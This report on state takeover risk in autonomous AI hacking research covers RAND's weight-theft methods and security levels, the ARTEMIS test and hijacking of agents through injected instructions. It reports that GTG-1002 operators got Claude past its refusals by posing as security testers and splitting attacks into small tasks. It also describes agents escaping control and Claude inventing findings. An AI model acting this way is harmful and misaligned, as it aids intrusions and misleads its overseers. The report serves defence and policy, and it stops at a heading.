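# Nation-State Involvement and Takeover Risk in Autonomous AI Hacking Research

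## What autonomous hacking systems are and how a state could gain control of one

An autonomous hacking agent is an AI model that uses software and hacking tools to plan and carry out intrusions into computer systems with little human direction. AI laboratories, government evaluators, universities, non-profit institutes, security firms and individual open-source developers build or test these agents, mostly to find a network's weaknesses before an attacker does. The same agent would be equally useful to an attacker. Many of these groups now see governments as the threat to plan for, because a foreign intelligence service might steal their work or their own government might order them to hand it over.

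### The parts of a hacking agent

An autonomous hacking system is built around a large language model, a program trained on enormous quantities of text to produce more of it, including computer code and commands. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its abilities, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without its developer. Because the model only produces text, ordinary software called a scaffold, or framework, passes its commands to other programs and returns the results. These programs, called tools, include many that human testers also use, such as scanners that list the machines on a network. The scaffold also keeps notes and sometimes divides the work among several copies of the model. A person writes the goal in plain language, together with the limits the system must respect.

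Penetration testing, which defenders have long hired people to do, means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A test runs through set phases: surveying the target, looking for flaws, using a flaw to get in, seeing how far an intruder could go from there, and reporting. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (T Y and Nath, 2026) explains that older software automated single steps while a human analyst did the thinking between them. In an agent, the model does that thinking in a loop of observing, planning and acting. According to *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), this strains current models because an agent has to make sense of output from very different tools, keep to one strategy over many steps, and decide when to switch to another line of attack.

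The model and the scaffold are easy to separate. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) point out that users can often swap the model after the tool-maker has released the tool. They cite cochise, a research prototype whose success rate rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of models that arrived around November 2025. A stolen scaffold may therefore improve whenever anyone releases a better model, and the tool-maker has no control over this.

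### One authorised test

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested ten human professionals and several agents on the computer science network of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnetworks. Before testing began, the researchers and the university agreed on a written policy. It protected testers who stayed within an agreed list of networks, and it barred anything that could knock a service offline, destroy data, lock people out of their accounts or trick staff into giving something away. A researcher watched every agent live and could stop it by killing the program, shutting down the machine it ran on, or cutting that machine's connection. A member of the university's IT staff also monitored the network.

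The team's own agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervisor, a changing set of sub-agents and a triage module. The supervisor works from a task list and scans the permitted networks. When a scan finds something of interest, the supervisor starts a sub-agent to investigate, with instructions the scaffold writes for that job. Up to eight sub-agents ran at once. The triage module tries to reproduce each claimed weakness and discards duplicates and false alarms. The remaining weaknesses went to the researchers, who worked with the IT staff to fix them. On long runs, ARTEMIS summarises its progress, clears its working memory and continues from where it stopped.

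The better of two ARTEMIS versions submitted 11 findings, nine of them valid, and came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It cost $59 an hour, compared with $60 for a human tester. The $18 an hour quoted in the paper's abstract is for the other version, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 alone, got 55 percent of its findings right and came seventh.

The scaffold seems to have contributed a lot. GPT-5 beat five of the ten professionals inside ARTEMIS, two inside Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, and none inside an academic scaffold called CyAgent. Two other products refused the task outright, while ARTEMIS met no refusals from the same models, a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to scaffolding and prompting. These results come from a single network and a small group of testers, so they should be read with caution. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and allowed actions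 they would normally have blocked, so the ranking cannot show how ARTEMIS would fare against defenders who were trying to stop it.

Defenders want such tests because there are too few people to do them. Happe and colleagues cite an estimate by ISC2, a professional association, of 4.7 million missing cybersecurity workers worldwide. The shortage affects public utilities and hospitals most, and *Preparing for Offensive Cyber Agents*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes federally supported trials of AI testing for them. Defenders also worry about acting too late. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that most assessments find China either already has models comparable to the strongest American ones for hacking or is slightly less than a year away from having them.

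Lin and colleagues went further and published ARTEMIS. They argue that the tool serves both attackers and defenders, that similar tools are easy to make, that regulators need evidence, and that other scientists must be able to repeat the work. These arguments may no longer hold. Happe and colleagues note that researchers used to reassure readers that their prototypes were too weak for real crime, but that the models of 2026 have undercut this reassurance.

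### What such a group holds

A state seeking control of an autonomous hacking system would first want the weights of the underlying model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, calls weights the "crown jewels" of an AI laboratory. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model of that class cost, by RAND's estimate, under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). To run a stolen model, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's basic design, which he may be able to infer from the weights.

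A laboratory or evaluator may also hold versions of a model with its refusals reduced. Commercial models decline many hacking requests, as the two products in the university test did, and an evaluator has to get past those refusals to measure what a model can do. Such a version is more useful to a thief than the public one because someone has already reduced its refusals.

Scaffold code is much smaller than a set of weights and harder to guard. The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, can stay on a few servers, and take time to copy out. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, found that know-how such as techniques and design ideas sits in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, so a conversation or a glimpse of a screen may be enough to leak it. The study covers methods that improve AI systems in general,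 but a good scaffold design is the same sort of know-how.

Testing also produces information that would help an attacker. In the university test, the human professionals alone found 49 weaknesses, and each of them found at least one that gave control of a system. The university repaired all the reported flaws before publication, but until then an attacker could have used the list of findings to break in. A group that tests many networks or widely used software holds many such lists. Test records, which in this case included screen recordings of the professionals and logs of the agents, show how skilled people and agents break into systems. Lin and colleagues kept their data on encrypted servers with restricted access. Testers can also hold credentials, since the participants received accounts on the university's network and some of the weaknesses they found exposed other people's passwords.

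### Four kinds of takeover

People use "takeover" loosely. In much writing on AI safety, it means machines seizing power from humanity. In RAND's lists of ways to steal from a laboratory, "military takeover" appears alongside armed break-in and means soldiers in the building. The word can refer to four different events, and a precaution that works against one may do nothing about another.

A foreign state may steal or copy the system. It then has its own copy of the weights, scaffold or findings, which the research group may never notice and cannot turn off. A state can copy a model without a break-in, for example through distillation, which trains a new model on the old one's answers. Once a developer has published an open-weight model, which anyone may download, RAND sees no further point in guarding any particular copy. The same goes for a free scaffold such as ARTEX, the open-source tool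 that state groups adopted in autumn 2026.

In a capture, an outsider takes control of an agent that somebody else is running, without stealing the system itself. An agent reads web pages, files and replies from other machines, and an attacker can plant instructions in that material. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), analyses a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Participants hijacked agents built on every model at least once, though they succeeded far more often with some models than others. The more capable models were not reliably safer.

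Those were general-purpose agents. T Y and Nath argue that hacking agents are more vulnerable, because the network under test is itself a source of untrusted text and may belong to someone hostile. Filters also struggle to separate permitted attack commands from forbidden ones, since the two differ mainly in their target. A captured hacking agent can attack victims its operators never chose. Lin and colleagues saw no such diversion in their test, but nothing suggests that anyone on that network was trying to cause one.

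The government of the country where a group is based can commandeer the group's system by ordering, pressuring or hiring the group to use it for the state. Hiring is the mildest form, and there can be little difference between a contractor and an instrument of the state. A 2026 article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, examined an American memo on a new programme under which private firms could run cyber operations for the government. The memo did not exclude operations by AI agents.

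Finally, the system may escape control, meaning that it acts outside what its operators authorised and they do not promptly stop it. An earlier Just Security article, *When AI Runs the Operations*, lists three ways this can happen: the agent drifts from its objective, an adversary subverts it, or several agents interact in ways nobody foresaw. The second is a form of capture, so the categories overlap. The article also points out that an agent able to defeat an enemy's defences and keep going under attack has many of the skills it would need to resist being switched off.

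The likelihood of this is disputed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts disagree about what combination of abilities a serious loss of control would require, and the system would also need an environment where it has, or can gain, the access to do harm. A hacking agent's work gives it much of that access. States may also own such agents. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) treats it as inevitable that armed forces will build them. It calls on governments to keep them from rogue actors, research ways to disable one that is out of control, and maintain non-digital fallbacks for critical infrastructure.

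| Kind of takeover | What the group loses | Who gains control | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or copying | Sole possession of weights, scaffold or findings | A foreign state | Guarded weights, vetted staff, secrets divided among few people |
| Capture | Command of an agent while it runs | An outsider, possibly state-backed | Distrust of everything the agent reads, firm limits on what it can reach |
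| Commandeering | The choice of what the system is for | The home government | Law: authorisation rules, contracts, independent oversight |
| Escape | The ability to stop the system | The system itself | Isolation, live monitoring, several independent off switches |

Defences against theft and against government takeover can also conflict. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that a company may need its own government's help to put in place some of the measures strong enough to keep out the most capable states. Accepting that help protects a laboratory better against theft, but it also gives access to the government, the only party that could commandeer the laboratory.

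### Why a state is a harder opponent than a criminal

RAND sorts attackers by the resources they can commit to a single operation, and its security levels for laboratories correspond to the same categories. It assumes that a well-known criminal gang has roughly ten experienced people, several months and up to $1 million. A standard operation by a leading state group involves about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million, and the top countries can each carry out more than a hundred such operations a year. For the few targets a great power cares about most, RAND assumes 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

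Even these figures may make defenders look safer than they are. An intelligence service that has already paid for a way into common software can reuse it, so the next break-in costs far less than developing the method did. As indications of scale, RAND notes that the US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020 and that an FBI director implied China has more than 175,000 hackers. Both numbers are imprecise, and the second comes from a rival, but no criminal gang comes close to either.

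A state's advantage in patience is harder to put a figure on. RAND reports that most advanced intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. Just Security cites the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, disclosed in 2015, in which Chinese intelligence spent months copying the security-clearance files of millions of government employees and contractors. A criminal gang eventually has to turn its access into money, which tends to give it away.

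States can also recruit insiders, and the methods RAND lists include bribery, extortion, seduction and placing a candidate in a job at the laboratory. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human spying above every other threat. Criminals can bribe employees too, but a state can do it on a larger scale and can threaten an employee's relatives at home. A state can also reach the hardware by tapping communications, planting devices, or entering a building at night or with guns. RAND puts disgruntled employees in the same class as criminal gangs. Of the 38 ways to steal model weights in its 2024 study, eight were probably out of reach for gangs and insiders but feasible for states.

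All of this rests on expert judgment. The people RAND interviewed largely agreed about what amateurs and gangs could do but disagreed much more about states, which matter most here. Several said that most of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public, so an estimate based on publicly known cases will be too low. But a state does not always need its best methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that exposed passwords, badly configured systems and careless former employees can let in even an amateur, and a government can use those too.

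A state's hackers have little fear of arrest, and on its own territory the state can compel companies and individuals to cooperate. RAND's 2024 study assumes a foreign thief working in secret, but it warns that model weights will be significantly harder for laboratories to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power on their own soil.

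## Up to 2024: the first warnings and a scale for protection against theft

The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, ran the first public tournament for autonomous hacking systems, the Cyber Grand Challenge. The final took place on 4 August 2016 at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas. The competing systems had eleven hours to find flaws in software, prove that the flaws were real and repair them, without any human help. DARPA wanted better automatic defence, but a system that proves a flaw by exploiting it can also attack. The systems predated large language models and relied on methods such as feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs until it crashed. They worked only on programs that DARPA had prepared for a simplified operating system. The winner, Mayhem, then competed against human teams in the convention's usual contest and finished last.

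Governments had little need for such machines because they already employed human hackers. RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of physical and digital implants. North Korea allegedly spends 10 to 20 percent of its military budget on hacking. States also stole from technology companies. Operation Aurora, an intrusion widely attributed to China, took trade secrets from Google and other leading American firms. But as far as outsiders knew, no AI laboratory in 2016 had anything that a spy agency could have turned into a hacking tool.

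The best-known early warning about AI was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published by Brundage, Avin and colleagues in February 2018. They argued that AI would make labour-intensive attacks, such as deceptive emails tailored to each victim, cheap enough to carry out in bulk. Much of their worry about states concerned the use of AI for surveillance and propaganda. They also asked researchers to weigh the risks before publishing and to consider controlling access to sensitive tools.

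### February 2024: state-backed groups try chatbots

Evidence of how state-backed groups were using AI came six years later. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (14 February 2024) announced that the company had worked with Microsoft to identify five such groups and had closed their accounts. Two had links to China (Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon), and one each to Iran (Crimson Sandstorm), North Korea (Emerald Sleet) and Russia (Forest Blizzard).

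According to OpenAI, the groups generally used its models to look up public information, translate text, find errors in code and do basic programming. Charcoal Typhoon, for instance, researched companies and security tools and debugged code. OpenAI described the help its models gave as "only limited, incremental capabilities". SecureWorld (2024), a trade publication, summarised the uses in Microsoft's account as reconnaissance, social engineering (tricking people into giving something away), writing scripts and avoiding detection. It also reported that AI offered little beyond what existing non-AI tools could do.

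OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, and it could only count the groups it had recognised. Still, a competent programmer could have done the tasks it listed without a chatbot. People were also still doing the hacking, asking questions and deciding what to do with the answers. By 2025 one state-backed group was running an espionage campaign through a commercial coding agent.

OpenAI could watch these groups and shut them out because they were using a model on its servers. A state could have escaped this control by stealing the weights, but in February 2024 it had little reason to, because the models did not yet help its hackers much.

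### April 2024: an agent that exploits published flaws

Two months later, an experiment suggested that the models could do more than those groups had used them for. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), by Daniel Kang and co-authors at the University of Illinois, tested whether a language model could break into real software by itself, which earlier work had shown only for toy websites. A one-day vulnerability is a publicly known flaw that some system owners have not yet fixed. The researchers collected 15 of them, mostly from the CVE database, the standard public catalogue of such flaws. They left out closed-source software because they needed flaws they could reproduce.

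They then gave a single agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, a set of tools and the catalogue's description of each flaw. It exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87 percent) with the descriptions and one (7 percent) without them. GPT-3.5 and the open-source models and vulnerability scanners tested exploited none, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes.

The gap between 87 and 7 percent is the most informative result about the threat. The agent was good at exploiting flaws that somebody had already described and poor at finding them. Exploiting known flaws is still dangerous, because owners are slow to repair them. RAND gives the example of SamSam, extortion software that attacked machines between 2015 and 2018 through flaws identified in 2010 to 2012. The 87 percent figure deserves less weight, since the sample had only 15 cases and was not random.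 Even a random sample of that size would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 60 to 98 percent.

OpenAI asked Kang's group not to publish the agent's prompts, the written instructions that steer the model, so the researchers offered them only on request. This probably made the agent a little harder to copy, but the paper still showed that a commercial model with ordinary tools was enough to build one. By 2025 the ARTEMIS researchers were publishing their whole scaffold.

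In a follow-up study, Kang and colleagues used teams of agents that passed messages to one another to exploit zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers. The 2026 survey calls the change "qualitative", because automated exploitation used to require expert knowledge, access to the source code and days of computing. The 2024 agent attacked one known flaw at a time. A year later, ARTEMIS could search a whole live network for weaknesses.

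GPT-4 was the only model in the April test that could exploit the vulnerabilities, and OpenAI controlled who used it. The other models' scores of zero therefore mattered to governments as much as GPT-4's 87 percent. A state that wanted this ability without OpenAI watching had to wait for a comparable open-weight model, build its own, or steal GPT-4's weights.

### RAND's attackers and their 38 methods

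RAND published its full study of that theft at the end of May 2024, after an interim version in 2023. According to RAND, at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked irreversibly. It cited a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who held senior or security posts at frontier AI companies and six who worked on information security for national security agencies.

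The lowest of the study's five classes of attacker is an amateur with some professional knowledge, several days and up to $1,000. The second is a capable professional looking for easy targets, with several weeks and up to $10,000. The third includes both criminal gangs and insiders. An insider has far less money and skill than a gang but starts with legitimate access, and RAND groups the two because defending against either costs about the same. The fourth is a state's standard operations, and the fifth is the few operations that the most capable states prioritize most.

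RAND then lists 38 methods of getting at the weights, grouped into nine families, and estimates how likely each class of attacker is to succeed with each method. The table shows one method from each family and omits the second class of attacker, the lone professional.

| Family, with number of methods | Example | Amateur | Gang or insider | Standard state operation | Top-priority state operation |
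|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code, 4 | Using a flaw that the software's maker has already fixed | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Compromising credentials, 4 | Social engineering | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Undermining access control, 4 | Flaws in the access system's own code | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Bypassing the main defences, 3 | Finding a less secure copy | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
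| Methods specific to AI, 5 | Distillation | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Special access to data or networks, 3 | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Physical access, 7 | Reaching the machines directly | Up to 20% | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Supply chain, 3 | Equipment and services the company buys | Up to 20% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Human intelligence, 5 | Bribery | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |

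These numbers describe attacks on a hypothetical average technology company with only basic, widely available security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even when several more steps remain, so the figure of over 80 percent for bribery does not mean that four in five attempts end with a stolen model. The scores are also a rounded summary of expert opinion, and most experts commented on only some of the methods.

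The table understates the danger in one respect, because each score refers to a single operation and a state can try again. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. At 40 percent each, it is 92 percent. Attempts against the same company are not independent, since a failed one may alert the defenders, but a patient attacker still has a better chance than a single score suggests.

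RAND's text gives the number of methods with the lowest score for every attacker except states as eight, but its table shows nine. The nine are extracting the model by querying it, planting backdoors in the access control system, reading signals that leak from the hardware, evading physical access controls, breaking into protected hardware, armed break-in, military takeover, placing a candidate in a job, and pressure on the organisation as a whole. Only the first is specific to AI. The rest are established spycraft, and a company that has planned only for criminals may have no defence against them.

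### The five security levels

Each of RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, matches one class of attacker. RAND placed each defence according to the weakest attacker with a realistic chance of using the method it blocks. Bribery, for example, is beyond the first two classes but well within reach of the third, so a programme to detect disloyal staff first appears at SL3. Getting an agent hired becomes realistic only for states, and a stronger version of the programme, with occasional tests of employees' integrity, appears at SL4.

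| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources behind one operation | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multi-factor login, regular software updates, a commercial cloud provider |
| SL2 | Professionals after easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside penetration tests, a response team always on call |
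| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | No direct reading of the weights, background checks, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard state operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Limits on outflow built into hardware, vetted investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a fully isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

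The levels are cumulative, so a laboratory at SL4 must also have everything required at SL1 to SL3. SL2 is mostly good security practice applied without gaps. Its threat model leaves out insiders, although RAND names them as one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

At SL3, RAND assumes that the attacker already has some access or knows something the defenders do not. It therefore wants even trusted staff to work with the weights through software that makes copying difficult. It suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code against the weights with limited output, at most 50 access the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. RAND admits that many common research tools for debugging or studying how a model works need full access and so break this rule.

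At SL4 the laboratory stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the most sensitive points. It adds confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted while the chip is using them. This measure drew some of the strongest agreement in the study, though in mid-2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for production use. The security team also needs people who have dealt with intelligence agencies.

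The definition of SL5 is weaker than the others. Systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" their attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND wrote that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024. Reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

RAND presents the levels as a rough guide, not as a standard or a compliance scheme. They cover little besides theft, and the study leaves out misuse through legitimate access, protection of source code, and tampering with the model. An outsider could still use a malicious web page to take control of an agent run by a laboratory at SL4, and the scale does not limit what the laboratory's home government may order.

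### What a limit on outflow can do

Model weights differ physically from most other secrets mainly in their size, and one SL4 measure uses this by limiting how much data can leave the servers. A 1-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits, so an unrestricted line that carries 100 gigabits a second can move it in 80 seconds, which leaves security staff almost no time to respond. If the hardware lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the servers, the same theft takes 100 days.

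The limit works because a model's legitimate output is small. At about six bytes per English word, 10 gigabytes a day is more than 1.6 billion words. A thief has to share that allowance with the laboratory's customers. If he uses only a tenth of it to avoid attention, the theft would take 1,000 days.

A thief may not need the whole terabyte, however. RAND notes that models still perform decently when each weight is stored in 4 bits. If the original uses 16 bits, the stolen copy shrinks to 250 gigabytes. Many models also have partly separate components, a design called mixture of experts, and RAND thinks a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. The table shows the effect of these savings under the example cap and under a much tighter cap of 400 kilobytes an hour, which RAND suggests for a server where researchers run their own code against the weights.

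| What the thief takes | Unrestricted 100-gigabit line | 10 gigabytes a day | 400 kilobytes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights, 1 terabyte | 80 seconds | 100 days | About 285 years |
| 4-bit copy, 250 gigabytes | 20 seconds | 25 days | About 71 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy, 62.5 gigabytes | 5 seconds | About 6 days | About 18 years |
| A scaffold of 10 megabytes | Under a thousandth of a second | About 90 seconds | About 25 hours |

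So under the looser cap, a theft that was meant to take 100 days can take six. RAND advises laboratories to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size, and preferably less. To make the six-day theft take 100 days again, a laboratory would have to cut the cap to 625 megabytes a day.

Even a well-chosen cap only delays a theft, and the delay helps only if somebody notices the theft. Since most advanced intruders stay hidden for years, 100 days may be too short. An intruder could also gain the power to change a limit set in software, which is why SL4 sets it in hardware. The cap applies only to the connection it is set on, so it cannot stop someone from walking out with a storage device or copying a second set of weights from a less protected server.

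For a group that builds hacking agents, the last row of the table may matter more than the first. The scaffold, the list of unrepaired flaws and the testers' passwords are all small enough to get through any cap that allows ordinary work. Distillation also gets past a cap, because the thief collects ordinary answers, which the cap has to let out.

The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about these limits. Some called them incredibly useful and said they would barely affect legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and ruinous for that work. Both may be right about different servers, because a tight cap is practical on a research machine, but a popular commercial service has to send out far more data, and a thief can hide in that traffic. RAND adds that the approach may fail if much smaller models acquire dangerous abilities.

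### The laboratories' chances

In 2022 Jeffrey Ladish, who then worked on security at Anthropic, and Lennart Heim, an AI governance researcher, published *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* on the Effective Altruism Forum. They expected states to take a strong interest in the most advanced AI, and they saw a large risk that highly capable attackers would break into AI developers or their suppliers to gain an edge. RAND later thanked Heim, among others, for help with its study.

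RAND's interviewees disagreed about how well model weights could be protected. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, including states, while others said no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on the low tens, while others thought such a large reduction was unnecessary or unworkable.

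RAND's judgment was closer to the pessimists'. It did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. That is a serious problem for a company that sells online access to its model. RAND also named eight urgent measures, including gathering all copies of the weights in a few monitored places, reducing the number of people with access, and hiring outsiders to attack the system as a real opponent would. Most were feasible within about a year, and the frontier laboratories had not fully carried them out. This is stronger evidence about the laboratories than any forecast, because RAND had spoken to 14 senior people at those companies. Progress since then seems to have been modest. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the non-profit FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier laboratories were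 finishing SL2 and moving to SL3.

Time was the other difficulty. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, discussed the interim version in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* and thought it "eminently plausible" that models would have significant importance for national security within two years, though the example given was biological weapons rather than hacking. The 2024 report estimated that defences against the most capable states might take five years to develop and install, and doubted that anyone would begin without being asked. If both guesses were right, models would be worth a great power's full effort to steal by about the end of 2025, but laboratories would be unable to keep that power out before about 2029.

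## 2025: state-backed hackers use a commercial coding agent

In September 2025 a hacking group used Anthropic's Claude, a leading American model, for espionage. The group worked through customer accounts, so it did not have to steal the model. It ran its attacks with Claude Code, a commercial coding agent that writes programs and runs commands for its user. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, investigated for ten days and published its findings on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which labels the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state.

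The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions and did not name the victims. Some press coverage confused the two numbers. For example, CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opened by reporting breaches at at least 30 organisations.

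### How the campaign worked

The group built a scaffold around Claude Code. An operator typed in a target, and the scaffold split the attack into small technical jobs, gave them to separate copies of Claude and carried the results from one job to the next. The group wrote little malware of its own. Most of the tools were open-source programs that penetration testers also use, and the scaffold connected them to the model through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software.

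Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the operators lied to it, claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and describing the intrusions as defensive testing. Splitting up the work also helped, because each job looked harmless on its own. The scaffold's design resembled that of ARTEMIS, the university test agent, but the ARTEMIS team had the network owner's permission.

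| Stage | What Claude did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Almost nothing | Which organisation to attack |
| Survey | Mapped the networks of several targets at once | Whether the results justified going further |
| Search for weaknesses | Found flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tested it | Whether to break in |
| Movement inside the network | Collected passwords and certificates and tried them on other systems | Whether to use them, especially on sensitive systems |
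| Data collection | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | What to copy out and keep |
| Records | Documented every step | Nothing |

In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw and get into a network, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In another, Claude took two to six hours to search and copy a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on it. The records Claude kept let one operator pick up where another had stopped. Anthropic also saw signs that the group passed its access to other teams after the first phase.

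### How much of the work the model did

Anthropic estimated, from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In a shorter post under the same title, Anthropic put the number of critical human decisions at perhaps four to six per campaign. At the peak Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second, a rate no human team could match. The post originally said "thousands of requests per second", and Anthropic corrected this a day later.

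The estimate leaves out the work of building the scaffold. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people built the scaffold and that this was the hardest part. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without the coding agent, and he did not call it fully automatic. Saving the work of ten people would matter more to a small group than to a large intelligence service, which already has the staff.

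Claude also frequently overstated its findings and invented results. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a critical discovery, so the operators had to check every claimed result. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but did not say how much time the checking took. The obstacle may not last, because software can do some of the checking, as the triage module in ARTEMIS did.

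### The evidence for a Chinese state group

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets matched what he would expect the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, to want. He also said the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and stopped during a Chinese holiday, and that there was more evidence he could not disclose.

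Working hours are weak evidence, since many people keep the same ones and a careful intruder can fake them. The overlap in infrastructure is much better evidence, but Anthropic did not publish it. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses and file fingerprints that defenders use to recognise an intruder they have not met before. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. A consultant quoted by The Stack called the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

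Others doubted that AI had made much difference. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but asked which tasks AI had really accelerated, where the model had failed and how often people had stepped in. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report "marketing guff", according to a BleepingComputer article in the AI Incident Database. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

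Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them publicly. His reply partly answers Beaumont but leaves Easterly's questions open. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the story, because its report recommends AI for defence, but it also had to admit that a customer had used its product for spying. Anthropic's account of what Claude did deserves more trust than its attribution, because it could see Claude's activity directly but had to infer who was behind the accounts.

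Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers chose a closely monitored American model when they had private ones and could have worked unobserved. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. Google's evidence suggests a simpler explanation, that state hackers use American models because they are good and easy to get. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, reports that several Chinese groups used Gemini, Google's own model. One of them, UNC795, used it several days a week to fix its code and do research.

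In the same February report, Google was more sceptical than Anthropic about how far state hackers had come. It had not yet seen any of them achieve "breakthrough capabilities" with AI, although its researchers mostly see what happens on Google's own services.

### Renting a model under a false identity

RAND's 2024 study dealt with the theft of model weights, on the assumption that a state would want them. GTG-1002 instead paid to use the model, as any customer can. A state that does this needs an account, a plausible story about who it is, and a scaffold. It does not have to buy the computing power to run a large model, and it can switch to a better model whenever the provider releases one. RAND's strictest security level would not have stopped the campaign, because no weights left Anthropic's servers.

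It was also not a takeover in any of the four senses, since Anthropic kept control of Claude and could cut the group off. The main disadvantage of renting a model, for attackers, is that the provider can see their requests, refuse them and close the account, as OpenAI had done in February 2024. But by 2025 the model was carrying out the intrusion itself, so a provider that was slow to notice that a customer was an impostor was hosting the attack in the meantime.

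State-linked groups have since tried to make themselves harder to notice. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes Chinese groups that used software to automatically register paid accounts and immediately cancel them, or that pooled many accounts behind a relay, which mixes many users' traffic so that the provider cannot easily follow any one of them. Google advises providers to look for the network infrastructure that such relays use.

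The false claim to be doing security work is harder to counter, because many real penetration testers and security researchers also ask models to find flaws and write code that exploits them. In late 2025 APT31, another Chinese state-backed group, posed to Gemini as a security researcher trying out a new tool called HexStrike. The group then had the model analyse methods of attack and test results against specific American targets. Google disabled the group's accounts.

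### HexStrike-AI and Villager

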